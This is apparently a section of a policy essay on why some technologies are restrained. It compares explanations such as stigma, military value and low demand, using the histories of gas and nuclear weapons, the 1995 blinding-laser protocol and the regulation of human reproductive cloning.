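The condition that few people want the technology matters more than the others, because low demand could explain nearly every success without stigma. Sandberg thinks nobody pursued human reproductive cloning simply because demand was so low. The general version of this explanation is that governments find it easiest to condemn technologies they do not want, so the list of successful bans fills up with technologies that would have gone undeveloped anyway. Because stigma and restraint appear together so often on that list, readers may wrongly conclude that one caused the other.

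Robert Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, applies this argument to weapons. He writes that the conventions on chemical and biological weapons were an easier case because some powerful countries thought these weapons less effective than others they had, and so had less need to worry about whether everyone complied. He then generalizes that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful."

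That rule is too strong. Even as the two most powerful states in the world, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on missile defences in 1972 and gave up a whole class of missiles in 1987. But they would not accept a limit that bound only one side. Trager himself thinks that, despite large-scale Soviet cheating, the Biological Weapons Convention probably greatly reduced the influence of germ weapons, partly because no scientist could admit to working on them.

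The low-demand explanation is also hard to test, because stigma works partly by reducing demand, as when officers stop asking for a weapon they could never use. After decades of condemnation, demand will be low under either explanation. The useful evidence comes from before the condemnation began, such as a funded programme, a paying customer or a military request. Maas's warning about hindsight also applies, since giving up a weapon does not prove that it was worthless.

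### Military value against horror

Scharre and Lamberth take a position between the two camps. They studied attempts at arms control from ancient Hindu law to the recent treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, and think success depends on whether a restriction is desirable to states and feasible. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing, and the danger of upsetting the political order or setting off a crisis. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can follow it, whether others can check that they do, and how many states have to agree.

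| Criterion | Where it helped restraint | Where it hindered restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Gas offered little advantage in the Second World War | Crossbows let a peasant kill a knight |
| Perceived horror | Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet in the First World War after reports that enemies tortured and killed men caught with it | Officials expected little harm from a weapon until they saw it used |
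| Clarity | "No gas" | Rules that allowed bombing of some targets and not others |
| Ability to comply | Total bans, which leave soldiers nothing to judge | Limits on how submarines could attack |
| Ability to check | Rival navies could see large warships under construction | States can make chemical weapons in secret |
| Number of states needed | Two, for the American and Soviet missile treaties | Nearly all, for firearms |

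Scharre and Lamberth add that success in restraining one weapon makes it easier to restrain others. The ancient aversion to poison helped bring about the modern bans on gas and germs, and the 1997 landmine treaty probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little, since armies have broken binding treaties and kept to tacit understandings. Scharre and Lamberth think that in the heat of war, soldiers hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind.

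The early treaties have a mixed record. Russia developed a bullet that exploded on hitting a person, and in 1868 it called the conference that banned all explosive projectiles under 400 grams. Armies now fire tracers and small grenades that technically violate this ban, but they rarely use bullets meant to burst inside the body. In 1899 governments banned dropping projectiles from balloons for five years, and they renewed the ban in 1907. Within a month of war breaking out in 1914, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. Air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during that war and hundreds of thousands elsewhere in the next, and states came to treat bombing as normal.

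Bombing is the hardest case for the view that a weapon's horror determines whether a taboo against it holds. It caused far more suffering than gas, yet the norm against gas grew stronger while the norm against bombing collapsed. Air forces wrongly believed that raids on cities would break the enemy's will and end a war quickly. The norm may also have collapsed because its rules were clumsy. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on bombers might have fared better than rules about targets.

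Scharre and Lamberth agree with the sceptics that military value is the most important factor in whether a ban succeeds, and that most successful bans concern weapons that are not particularly effective. But they reject the conclusion that states never restrict a useful weapon. Most states refrain from using gas, even though the threat of it alone makes enemy troops fight in masks, which restrict their sight, breathing and aim.

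They count restraint at any stage, from development to use, as a success, so their verdicts need some care on the question of development. A rule that stops a weapon from being fired but lets factories keep making it would count. They also include the neutron bomb among the weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly agreed not to pursue, which is generous, given that Reagan ordered neutron warheads into production. Nobody measures value or horror on a fixed scale, so it is easy to let the known outcome influence judgments of both.

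### Gas and the bomb

Chemical and nuclear weapons make a useful comparison because there is some independent evidence about how strongly people condemn each. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 American adults to judge imaginary strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. They randomly varied the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths to isolate the effect of the weapon. Respondents disliked nuclear strikes slightly more than chemical ones, by 0.14 standard deviations, and disliked both more than conventional strikes, by over half a standard deviation.

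An earlier experiment found the opposite. In *Experimental evidence on the strength of nuclear and chemical weapon “taboos”* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2023), 2,350 Americans and Britons were more averse to chemical strikes than to nuclear ones, even though they judged nuclear weapons more destructive. Together, the surveys suggest that the two stigmas are similarly strong. But they measure what ordinary citizens think about use, so they cannot show what ministers felt when the treaties were being negotiated.

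Gas has much less military value than nuclear weapons. In the First World War, armies fired 66 million gas shells, and gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead. Troops with protective gear mostly survived it. No similar protection exists against a nuclear weapon, which can decide a war.

States have treated chemical and nuclear weapons accordingly. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits development, production and stockpiling as well as use. Nearly every state has joined it, and by 2022 inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 percent of declared stocks. The nuclear ban treaty has no nuclear-armed members. But nuclear weapons have the better record on use, since Iran and Iraq both used gas extensively in their war in the 1980s, and Syria used it before and after joining the convention. Although the two stigmas are roughly equal in strength, the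 one on gas has done more to stop states from making the weapon, while the one on nuclear weapons has done more to stop states from using it.

Military value explains much of this. Nuclear weapons can deter many kinds of attack without being fired, whereas gas deters little except gas attacks. A state has hardly any reason to keep gas once it and its enemies have sworn off using it.

The comparison between chemical and nuclear weapons is not controlled, because the two affected each other. According to Allison and colleagues, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Vipin Narang found that states seeking such weapons for deterrence become much less interested in chemical and biological weapons once they have nuclear ones. Some of the restraint on chemical weapons may therefore depend on the nuclear arsenals that stigma has failed to remove. The chemical treaty also has the advantage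 of inspection, and it is unclear how much of the difference would remain without it.

The stigma on gas also acted slowly. Governments banned the firing of gas shells in 1899, before anyone had an effective one. Germany tried them without effect in October 1914 and January 1915. In April 1915 it released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters at Ypres, then argued that the ban covered only projectiles. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade use, and the main powers of the Second World War kept to it on the battlefield with few exceptions. But four of them each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, and Germany developed nerve agents. Governments prohibited the development of chemical weapons only after armies had spent most of a century learning how little gas achieved.

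Neither side knew that in 1914. Both were desperate to break the stalemate, and gas looked as if it might do so. Germany was also afraid that France would have gas weapons first. American newspapers may have fed that fear by reporting on a French poison gas shell that did not exist.

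## Blinding lasers: what the 1995 ban forbids

In September 1994 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, published the brochure *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The ICRC wanted governments to ban blinding lasers before armies had decades of experience with their effects. In October 1995 governments adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, the fourth protocol to a 1980 convention on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately.

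No army had fielded blinding lasers in large numbers before the 1995 protocol, so it looks like the best example of a norm that stopped a weapon early. But because the protocol prohibits only their use and transfer, any effect on development had to be indirect.

The eye is unusually vulnerable to lasers because it focuses a visible or near-infrared beam onto the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back, making the beam roughly 100,000 times as intense. The beam can burn the retina or burst its blood vessels in less time than a blink, and doctors cannot reverse the damage. Armies have used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs since the 1960s, and many of these devices can also blind people.

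### How the ban came about

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland submitted a draft resolution to an international Red Cross conference, suggesting that existing law might already forbid using lasers to blind people. A few states interested in the weapons opposed it. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most of the others took the idea for science fiction. Sweden met the same indifference at the United Nations in 1986 and 1987.

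The ICRC convened four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. One compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. According to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996), the ICRC's evidence was that half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, whereas blinded soldiers never do. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether the law already prohibited blinding, but most participants wanted a treaty. Many other officials doubted that there were any limits on harming enemy soldiers in battle.

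Governments agreed to review the 1980 convention because of public anger about landmines, and Sweden pressed them to leave room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers and only the United States openly opposed it.

Two events that spring ended the indifference. Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, offered a tripod-mounted laser called the ZM-87 for sale at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its power to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) recounts how the organization revealed ten American laser weapon programmes in May, five of them dormant. Fifty-one members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry in July. On 1 September Perry announced that the United States prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support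 a ban. Unenhanced vision means sight with the naked eye, spectacles or contact lenses.

The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September. The chairman of the laser talks set aside four half-days for them. A small group of states settled the hardest wording on the evening of 3 October, and the conference adopted the protocol on 13 October.

### What the protocol prohibits

The delegates worked from a draft of January 1995, which was broader in some respects and narrower in others.

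| Conduct | Draft of January 1995 | Protocol IV |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding people with any laser | Prohibited as a method of warfare | States must take all feasible precautions to avoid it |
| Using a laser weapon built to blind | Prohibited if blinding is its primary purpose | Prohibited if permanent blinding of unenhanced vision is any of its intended combat functions |
| Transfer | Not mentioned | Prohibited |
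| Production | Prohibited, in brackets that marked disagreement | Not mentioned |
| Research and development | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Incidental blinding | Permitted | Permitted, including by lasers used against optical equipment |

The delegates dropped the general rule against blinding because Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the delegates should worry about the victims, but the final text puts the duty to avoid blinding on states, which must train their forces and take other practical measures.

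Ten states wanted to prohibit production. Four objected that a production ban would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the chairman agreed that it would require intrusive inspections. None of the drafts that Doswald-Beck reproduces mentions development. Governments had agreed to ban the development of chemical weapons two years earlier, but they chose not to go that far for lasers, although their final declaration recognized the need for a "total prohibition".

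The protocol therefore allows a state to research, develop, produce and stockpile the weapons it may not use. It also allows the use of dazzlers, which are lasers meant to overwhelm sight temporarily, although a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a closer one. Human Rights Watch quotes two specialists, Bengt Anderberg and Myron Wolbarsht, who thought it almost impossible to dazzle someone in daylight without causing permanent damage.

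The exception for optical equipment is wider than it looks. A laser aimed at a camera or an electronic night sight damages the device, but one aimed at binoculars passes through them and burns the eyes of the person holding them. Doswald-Beck and Peters both argue that such blinding is deliberate and cannot count as incidental. But the ban on weapons covers only those designed to blind unenhanced vision, so a weapon designed solely to blind people through magnifying sights seems to fall outside it.

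The definition of blindness creates another gap. The protocol sets the threshold at vision below 20/200, "measured using both eyes". A person with 20/200 vision must be 20 feet away to see what most people see at 200. Read literally, the definition leaves out a soldier who loses the sight of one eye. John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries, told delegates that the test measures blurring and does not suit a wound that destroys part of the retina. Some delegates insisted on a figure so that they could tell when someone had broken the rule, and one delegation said its weapons designers needed it too.

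### The programmes after the ban

American companies had been developing laser weapons under military contracts since the mid-1970s. By 1995, according to some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on them without fully fielding one. It had sent two prototype systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War, but troops did not use them there.

The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, or LCMS, a 42-pound device mounted on a rifle. The Army said it could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet. On 31 August 1995, the day before Perry's announcement, the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for 50 of them and 25 low-power training versions, as a first step towards buying about 2,500. The Pentagon cancelled the programme on 5 October, while its delegates in Vienna were finishing the protocol.

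The Pentagon had always described the LCMS as a weapon against optical equipment, which the protocol allows states to attack. Human Rights Watch thought Perry had worded his policy to protect the LCMS. The cancellation therefore went beyond what the new rule clearly required. A Pentagon spokesman said Perry wanted to take the lead by "swearing off the development and use" of lasers intended to blind people.

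Some officers read the protocol more narrowly. In November 1995 an Army legal memorandum concluded that governments had meant to prohibit only mass blinding and that blinding an individual soldier remained legal. Perry rejected this in a letter in May 1996. He acknowledged that research, development and production were still lawful, but said that the Pentagon had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using".

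Many governments have a legal reason to think as Perry did. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions obliges its members to check, while they are still studying or developing a weapon, whether they could lawfully use it. The Pentagon's own rules also require legal reviews of weapons. Army lawyers approved the LCMS in 1994, when no treaty specifically banned blinding lasers.

The evidence about the ZM-87 is weaker. China's delegate welcomed the protocol, and Doswald-Beck reported "indications" that Norinco had taken the laser off the market. She knew of no other programme for lasers aimed at people. However, she was writing within a year of the ban, and nobody had carried out inspections.

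Dazzlers remained in use after the ban. Before it, troops covering the UN withdrawal from Somalia had carried the US Air Force's Saber 203, a laser that fits in a grenade launcher. The laboratory that developed it said the visible beam frightened off people who feared a bullet would follow. American soldiers later carried green dazzlers in Iraq.

### Stigma, low value or fear of the same weapon

There is a strong case that blinding lasers had little military value. Human Rights Watch had an obvious motive for calling them useless, but Pentagon officials agreed. Jan Lodal, a senior policy official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. The operator of a laser needs a direct line of sight and often cannot tell whether the beam has hit anyone, and smoke and dust weaken the beam. The Pentagon had cancelled two earlier systems before the ICRC began its campaign,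 one for tanks and helicopters in 1983 and one for helicopters in 1986. However, the Army was still planning in July 1995 how troops would use the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS).

Low value does not explain the timing, though, because the usefulness of the LCMS did not change between 31 August and 5 October 1995. The Army wanted it, and the Marine Corps ranked a laser for the same job fourteenth among its 29 close-combat equipment needs. Keeping the programme became politically harder because of a public campaign, pressure from Congress and a conference at which the United States had been almost alone. Still, the first order was small and the Army planned another review in 1997, so the programme might have failed later even without a treaty.

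Governments were also ashamed enough of the weapon to deny having it before any treaty singled it out. American military lawyers had held since 1988 that blinding enemy soldiers with lasers was legal, but the Pentagon told Congress in March 1995 that it had no lasers intended mainly to blind people permanently. Nearly every government that spoke publicly on the subject said the same.

A third explanation is fear of facing the same weapon. A rich army with many optical instruments had more to lose from the spread of portable lasers than it could gain by firing them. The Marines worried that cheap, adjustable lasers would make it dangerous for their own troops to use binoculars. In 1990 medical experts estimated that a quarter to a half of soldiers without eye protection would suffer laser damage in a battle where the enemy used such weapons. The Pentagon spokesman who explained the cancellation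 of the LCMS also spoke of a chance to stop the weapon's proliferation.

These motives probably worked together. The weapon had little value, so it was easy to give up, and fear of proliferation made the Pentagon want others to give it up too. Stigma best explains why the Pentagon also cancelled a device that it could have defended as lawful. But no army had to give up a laser it relied on. Britain, which had said that the January draft would force it to restrict ordinary lasers and so reduce accuracy, and France, which wanted to keep the option of disabling sensors, both kept what they needed.

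### Reported victims before 1995

Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet used in battle. Even the 1868 ban on exploding bullets may not qualify, since Human Rights Watch quotes Ulysses S. Grant complaining about their use in the American Civil War. A more serious challenge to Doswald-Beck's description is the claim that Iraqi lasers injured the eyes of thousands of Iranians during the war of 1980 to 1988.

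The claim spread through *Anti-Personnel Lasers*, a Federation of American Scientists page last updated in November 1998. It reports "over 4000 documented eye casualties" and cites the number as a sign that Iraq used some lasers specifically to injure eyes. But it also says that the most likely cause was the rangefinders on Iraqi tanks, and that a report of Iraq fielding lasers as weapons against people was unconfirmed.

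A laser-safety website traced much of the passage in *Blinding weapons* to an August 1990 bulletin by the US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center. The bulletin said that laser injuries had probably occurred but did not give the figure of 4,000. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org, a defence information site, said the figure came from a document the CIA produced in June 1997. He considered the document authentic but its origin hard to establish. The figure therefore appeared nearly two years after the ban, and no published case records support it.

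US Army researchers Harris, Lincoln and colleagues are more cautious in *Laser Eye Injuries in Military Occupations* (2003), saying only that many Iranian soldiers had eye injuries "suspicious of laser exposure". They also explain that any total is unreliable because many laser beams are invisible, so victims may not know what hit them, while other people blame lasers for irritation from sun or dust.

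Some earlier injuries are better documented. Chinese doctors described laser injuries from the conflict with Vietnam in the late 1970s. In the 1991 Gulf War, a 24-year-old American looking through a magnifying scope saw an orange-red flash from a position about 3,000 metres away. He lost the central vision in one eye, and the Army discharged him. Investigators suspected a ruby laser.

The Soviet cases are less clear. Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* describes a 1987 report in which the CIA accused Soviet forces of deliberately blinding Chinese troops in 1969 and, later, fighters in Afghanistan. The CIA has redacted the whole section on these episodes. The military historian David Isby thought the Soviets had probably used ordinary rangefinders in Afghanistan.

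Lasers had almost certainly damaged soldiers' eyes before 1995, but no laser built to blind people has a confirmed victim. Governments banned the purpose-built weapon in advance and let armies keep the instruments that had probably caused most of the injuries, provided they took care with them. The reports were not secret, since Human Rights Watch cited the 1990 bulletin just before the conference. Yet the ICRC put the men blinded by gas in 1918 on its cover. The campaign seems to have drawn more on the old horror of gas than on anything lasers had done, which complicates its use as an example of stigma without prior victims.

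### Compliance since 1995

The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998, and 109 countries had joined by 2018, according to Montalvan's *China -outlaws of the sea* (2023). Indonesia is among the countries that still have not joined.

Some of the best-documented injuries since then came from friendly fire. Physics Today's *GIs blinded, hospitalized by laser ‘friendly fire’* (2009) cites a US military report of twelve incidents with green lasers in a single unit in Iraq over a few months. The incidents involved 14 soldiers and left one blind in one eye. Misused dazzlers may have been responsible. The protocol's definition of permanent blindness, read literally, would not cover that soldier.

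Ukraine has made the most direct accusation of hostile use. In October 2018, a border guard saw a yellow flash through binoculars and lost 80 percent of the function of his right eye. The border service called it the seventh case since 2014 of Russian-led forces using blinding lasers. At least five of the victims almost fully recovered. Nobody publicly identified the device, so these cases could involve a banned weapon, a rangefinder or a dazzler.

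China's record is the most disputed. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American outlet, quoted the Chinese military's newspaper as saying that China "has been updating its home-made blinding laser weapons". A State Department official worried that the weapons violated the protocol. But the Chinese newspaper also said that they interfered with night-vision and laser equipment, and the protocol permits attacks on equipment. If the lasers were designed to blind people, the protocol would forbid China to use or transfer them, but not to make them.

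Chinese forces have used dazzlers. SeaLight's *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook Laser Dazzling* lists incidents involving American and Australian aircraft since at least 2018, and one in February 2023 in which a Chinese coast guard cutter dazzled a Philippine ship escorting a resupply mission. Asia Times describes a later standoff in which Chinese personnel aimed what appeared to be a blinding laser at Philippine troops recording the encounter. Temporary dazzling does not breach the ban, which may be why it has become a routine form of harassment.

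Armies have begun to field much more powerful lasers for shooting down drones. China showed one, the LY-1, at a parade in September 2025, and Israel formally deployed one for air defence that December. Army Recognition's *China installs LY-1 laser weapon on second Type 071 amphibious landing ship* lists the LY-1's targets as small drones, helicopters and slower cruise missiles. The War Zone's *China’s Imposing LY-1 High-Power Laser Weapon Unveiled At Huge Military Parade* quotes a Chinese state newspaper as saying that shipborne lasers can also damage the optical sensors of enemy weapons.

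Hera, Daniel and Miftahur (2026), in *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV*, argue that the weapon raises urgent legal concerns in Southeast Asia, where China is bound by the protocol and Indonesia is not. The LY-1 is lawful if judged by its declared purpose, which is to attack machines. But machines such as helicopters have crews, and the ban would apply if blinding them were one of the functions China designed the laser for. Outsiders have no agreed way to find out. In 1995 Austria proposed an article that would at least have required members to consult each other about suspected breaches, but the delegates ran out of time to negotiate it.

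## Human reproductive cloning: moral rejection or low demand

As far as anyone knows, no human clone has been born. Grace and Aguirre both count human cloning among the technologies that people chose not to pursue, while Sandberg thinks hardly anyone wanted it. The US Army was about to buy some blinding lasers, but it is unclear how much demand for human cloning there was for condemnation to stop.

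A clone is a genetic copy of another individual. To make one by nuclear transfer, scientists take an egg, remove the nucleus, which holds nearly all its DNA, and fuse the egg with a body cell from the animal they want to copy. An electric shock helps start the egg dividing as if a sperm had fertilized it. In reproductive cloning, doctors would place the embryo in a womb to be carried to birth. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists grow the embryo for five or six days, then take stem cells from it, which destroys it. Stem cells can turn into other kinds of cell, and researchers hoped to use them to grow tissue that a patient's immune system would not reject.

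Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal, was born in July 1996 at the Roslin Institute in Scotland after about 250 failed attempts. The news leaked on 23 February 1997. Many commentators expected a human clone within a few years, according to Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* President Bill Clinton called human cloning "morally unacceptable", and Britain's fertility regulator said it would not license the technique as a treatment, according to *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning*. The law professor Greely (2020) writes in *Human reproductive cloning* that governments rushed either to ban human cloning or to announce they had already banned it, although nobody had yet tried it.

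### A rule against births

Most of the rules that followed apply once someone tries to turn a cloned embryo into a baby.

| Rule | What it forbids | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO declaration on the human genome, 1997 | Reproductive cloning | Nobody legally |
| Council of Europe protocol, 1998 | Trying "to create a human being genetically identical to another human being" | States that ratify it |
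| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, 2000 | Reproductive cloning | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law |
| British Act of Parliament, 2001 (since replaced) | Placing in a woman an embryo made other than by fertilization | Everyone in Britain |
| UN declaration, 2005 | Human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life | Nobody legally |
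| Chinese criminal law, since 2021 | Implanting a cloned human embryo in a human or animal body, in serious cases | Everyone in China, with up to seven years in prison |

Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, notes that only 23 of the Council of Europe's 47 members had ratified its protocol on human cloning. Masci (2017) counted more than 40 countries with a formal ban, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. That is about a fifth of the world's countries, so Sandberg's remark that most countries banned cloning is an overstatement. China has acted since then. In the US, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills after Dolly, but none became law, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. A 1996 rule bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, though private companies and some states continued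 to fund it.

France and Germany proposed a binding world treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. Almost no government defended the practice, and 63 science academies asked the UN for a universal ban, according to Lorenzi, in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*. The academies also wanted research cloning to remain legal, and the treaty failed over this issue. The United States, Costa Rica and Italy were among the governments that held that destroying a cloned embryo takes a human life. They feared that a treaty banning only reproductive cloning would seem to approve of the research. Countries that allowed the research could not accept a complete ban. The Washington Times (2005) reports that the French and German plan had broad support until the Bush administration fought to extend it to all cloned embryos.

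The UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration on human cloning after three and a half years of talks, which Arsanjani (2017) calls "intense and emotionally charged" in *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*. The declaration passed on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asks governments to ban human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity, which leaves each of them to decide which kinds of cloning do. Britain voted against the text and said it would not affect British research, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

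People within countries also disagreed more about research cloning than about reproductive cloning. In 2002, President George W. Bush's bioethics council unanimously recommended banning reproductive cloning but voted only 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on research cloning, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Pattinson and Caulfield (2004) surveyed thirty countries in *Variations and voids* and found that no two had identical rules and that they agreed only on rejecting reproductive cloning.

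UNESCO's bioethics experts tried to revive the treaty. According to Langlois, who sat in on some of the meetings, they recommended a convention in 2008, changed their minds in 2009 and recommended one again in 2010. Germany had proposed a treaty in 2001 but now preferred to leave things as they were. By 2011 some of the experts doubted that the risk of a clone feeling bound to repeat another person's life was a strong enough reason to object to cloning. UNESCO dropped the matter that year, and a renewed call for a ban in 2015 had led to no practical progress when Langlois was writing.

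The norm that governments share therefore covers bringing a clone to birth, and each country makes its own rules about the research. A medical technique, unlike a warhead, is first used in the last step of its development, when it is first tried in a patient. Nobody can finish developing reproductive cloning without implanting an embryo in a woman, so a rule against births also stops development just short of completion, whether or not the drafters meant it to.

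### Kass on repugnance

Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist at the University of Chicago, gave the moral objection its best-known form. He testified to a US advisory commission less than three weeks after the news of Dolly, and expanded that testimony in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass 1998). Kass argues that nobody can fully explain the horror of incest between father and daughter, or of eating human flesh, yet nobody doubts the horror for that reason. In such cases, he writes in a passage that Econlib (2009) quotes, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it." Kass thinks people should trust their revulsion at cloning in the same way.

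The obvious objection to Kass's argument is that large majorities once felt revulsion at interracial marriage. Someone who relies on repugnance needs a way to tell wisdom from prejudice, and that seems to require the kind of reasons Kass says people may lack. Econlib's Bryan Caplan also questions the argument, even though he is an ethical intuitionist who thinks moral theories should start from simple concrete cases.

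Kass also assumes that most people share the revulsion. A paper in the Journal of Medical Ethics, summarized on a BMJ blog, tested this assumption. Americans mostly said that the prospect of human cloning made them anxious and curious. This is only initial evidence from one country, but if it is right, cloning is not quite a taboo, because people who are curious about an act are willing to discuss it. Anxiety is enough to support a ban, but it could fade as people get used to the idea.

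Kass thought that banning only the birth of cloned children would not be enough. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, Kass supported a bill that would also have banned cloned embryos, telling Congress that once laboratories had made them, "the eugenic revolution will have begun". The bill failed, and laboratories later made cloned embryos. More than a decade afterwards there is no confirmed cloned child, so the line between making cloned embryos and implanting them has held better than Kass feared.

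### What the permitted research achieved

Cloning human embryos turned out to be difficult. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported cloning them and deriving stem cells from them, but by December 2005 others had shown the work to be fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University used more than 15,000 monkey eggs before reporting stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007. In 2008 the biotechnology company Stemagen reported cloning human embryos from adult skin cells, but it did not derive stem cells from them. Mitalipov's team derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, using fetal cells and adding caffeine to the liquid in which the embryos grew. In 2014 it reported the same result with adult cells. Other laboratories soon repeated the work.

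None of the cloned monkey embryos in Oregon became a baby. In January 2018 a Chinese group led by Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu announced the first two monkeys cloned by nuclear transfer. According to Greely, this took about 80 embryos and six pregnancies. In 2024 a team that included Sun and Liu reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had survived for more than two years. The team had replaced the part of the cloned embryo that forms the placenta with cells from an ordinary fertilized embryo, because faulty placentas seemed to be one reason clones died in the womb. All of these monkeys were cloned from fetal cells, and scientists have not yet managed to raise a healthy monkey cloned from an adult.

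By 2018 scientists had shown that human embryos can be cloned and that cloned primate embryos can develop into healthy infants. As far as Greely could tell, nobody had transferred a cloned human embryo to a womb.

### Why few people may have wanted it

If cloning worked as well in people as it did in monkeys in 2018, one live birth would take about 40 embryos and three pregnancies, two of which would fail. Each embryo needs at least one egg, so women would have to go through hormone treatment and minor surgery to supply the eggs, and other women would have to carry pregnancies that would probably end in loss. A child who survived might be ill in ways nobody could predict. No sensible clinic would offer such a treatment, even in a country where nobody thought cloning was wrong, and most patients would refuse it.

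It is also hard to say who the patients would be. Infertile couples can already use in vitro fertilization (IVF) or donated eggs and sperm. Parents who have lost a child might want a copy, but they would get a different child with the same genes. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British geneticist quoted by DW, calls it "nonsense" to say that a clone replaces a dead pet, because an animal's nature also depends on its environment. A person's nature depends on environment even more than an animal's does.

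Research cloning lost much of its purpose too. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 he and James Thomson each did the same with human cells. Like stem cells from a cloned embryo, these cells carry the patient's own DNA, but making them takes no eggs or embryos. Laboratories that might have perfected cloned human embryos for medical reasons no longer needed to. From 2012, people who wanted to design children could turn to the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which promised to let them change a child's genes rather than only copy an existing person's.

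This explanation fits some facts that are otherwise hard to explain. Nobody is known to have cloned a child in the United States, which never passed a federal ban, or in China before 2021. Public interest in making a human clone faded after the early 2000s, although the laws hardly changed and the technique became far more practical.

### Danger as a moral objection

The main weakness of the low-demand explanation is that it treats danger as purely practical. A dangerous motorcycle puts off its rider, but the risks of cloning fall mostly on the child and the woman carrying the child. Refusing to impose those risks on a child for the sake of an adult's wish is a moral judgment. Progress Educational Trust's *The case against human cloning* makes this argument, calling the risks to the first cloned children unjustifiable. The US advisory commission that heard Kass reached agreement in 1997 because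 the technique was not yet safe. Langlois finds that both sides of the debate mostly agreed that it would be unethical to try cloning for now, and *Human cloning as reproductive means in future* lists safety among the shared values behind the prohibition.

However, an objection based on safety is weaker than a taboo because it no longer applies once the technique becomes safe. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, which opposes cloning, warns that arguments for cloning may gain ground if the dangers seem to diminish, and admits that the deeper sources of opposition are hard to put into words.

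Lawmakers seem to have objected to more than the danger of cloning. *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice* compares cloning with solo reproduction, in which one person would supply both the egg and the sperm. That is also very risky, because the child could inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. Australia and Singapore ban cloning but have no statute against solo reproduction. Their laws depend on whether an egg and a sperm have fused, which has little to do with how dangerous the procedure is. But legislators may not have thought of solo reproduction when they wrote these laws.

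A second reply is that stigma kept cloning dangerous. Doctors improved IVF by treating patients, and they cannot improve human cloning that way if they are never allowed to try it. Opposition to outdoor tests has similarly limited what solar geoengineering researchers can learn. But breeders have been free to improve animal cloning since 1996, and the stigma against cloning humans does not explain why so few cloned monkeys survive. Animal work could have made the method much safer than it is now before anyone needed a human volunteer.

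A third reply to the low-demand explanation is that people already pay to clone animals. Companies in the United States, China and South Korea clone pets, and the singer Barbra Streisand had two puppies cloned from a dog that died in 2017. The world's champion polo team has ridden cloned ponies. Greely says that the market is small but the firms survive. If people pay for a copy of a dog despite being told that it won't be the same animal, a few would probably pay for a copy of a child. Low demand can explain why there is no human cloning industry, but it explains less well why no one has even tried, since one rich customer and one skilled team would be enough. Greely points out that there are more self-regarding billionaires than ever, and that some openly pursue immortality.

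### The clones that nobody saw

Several people announced plans to clone a human being in the years when condemnation was loudest. Richard Seed, an American physicist, got great publicity for his plans but seems to have done nothing. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, promised a clone within two years. Both later claimed to have started pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. Zavos was still talking about his efforts in 2008.

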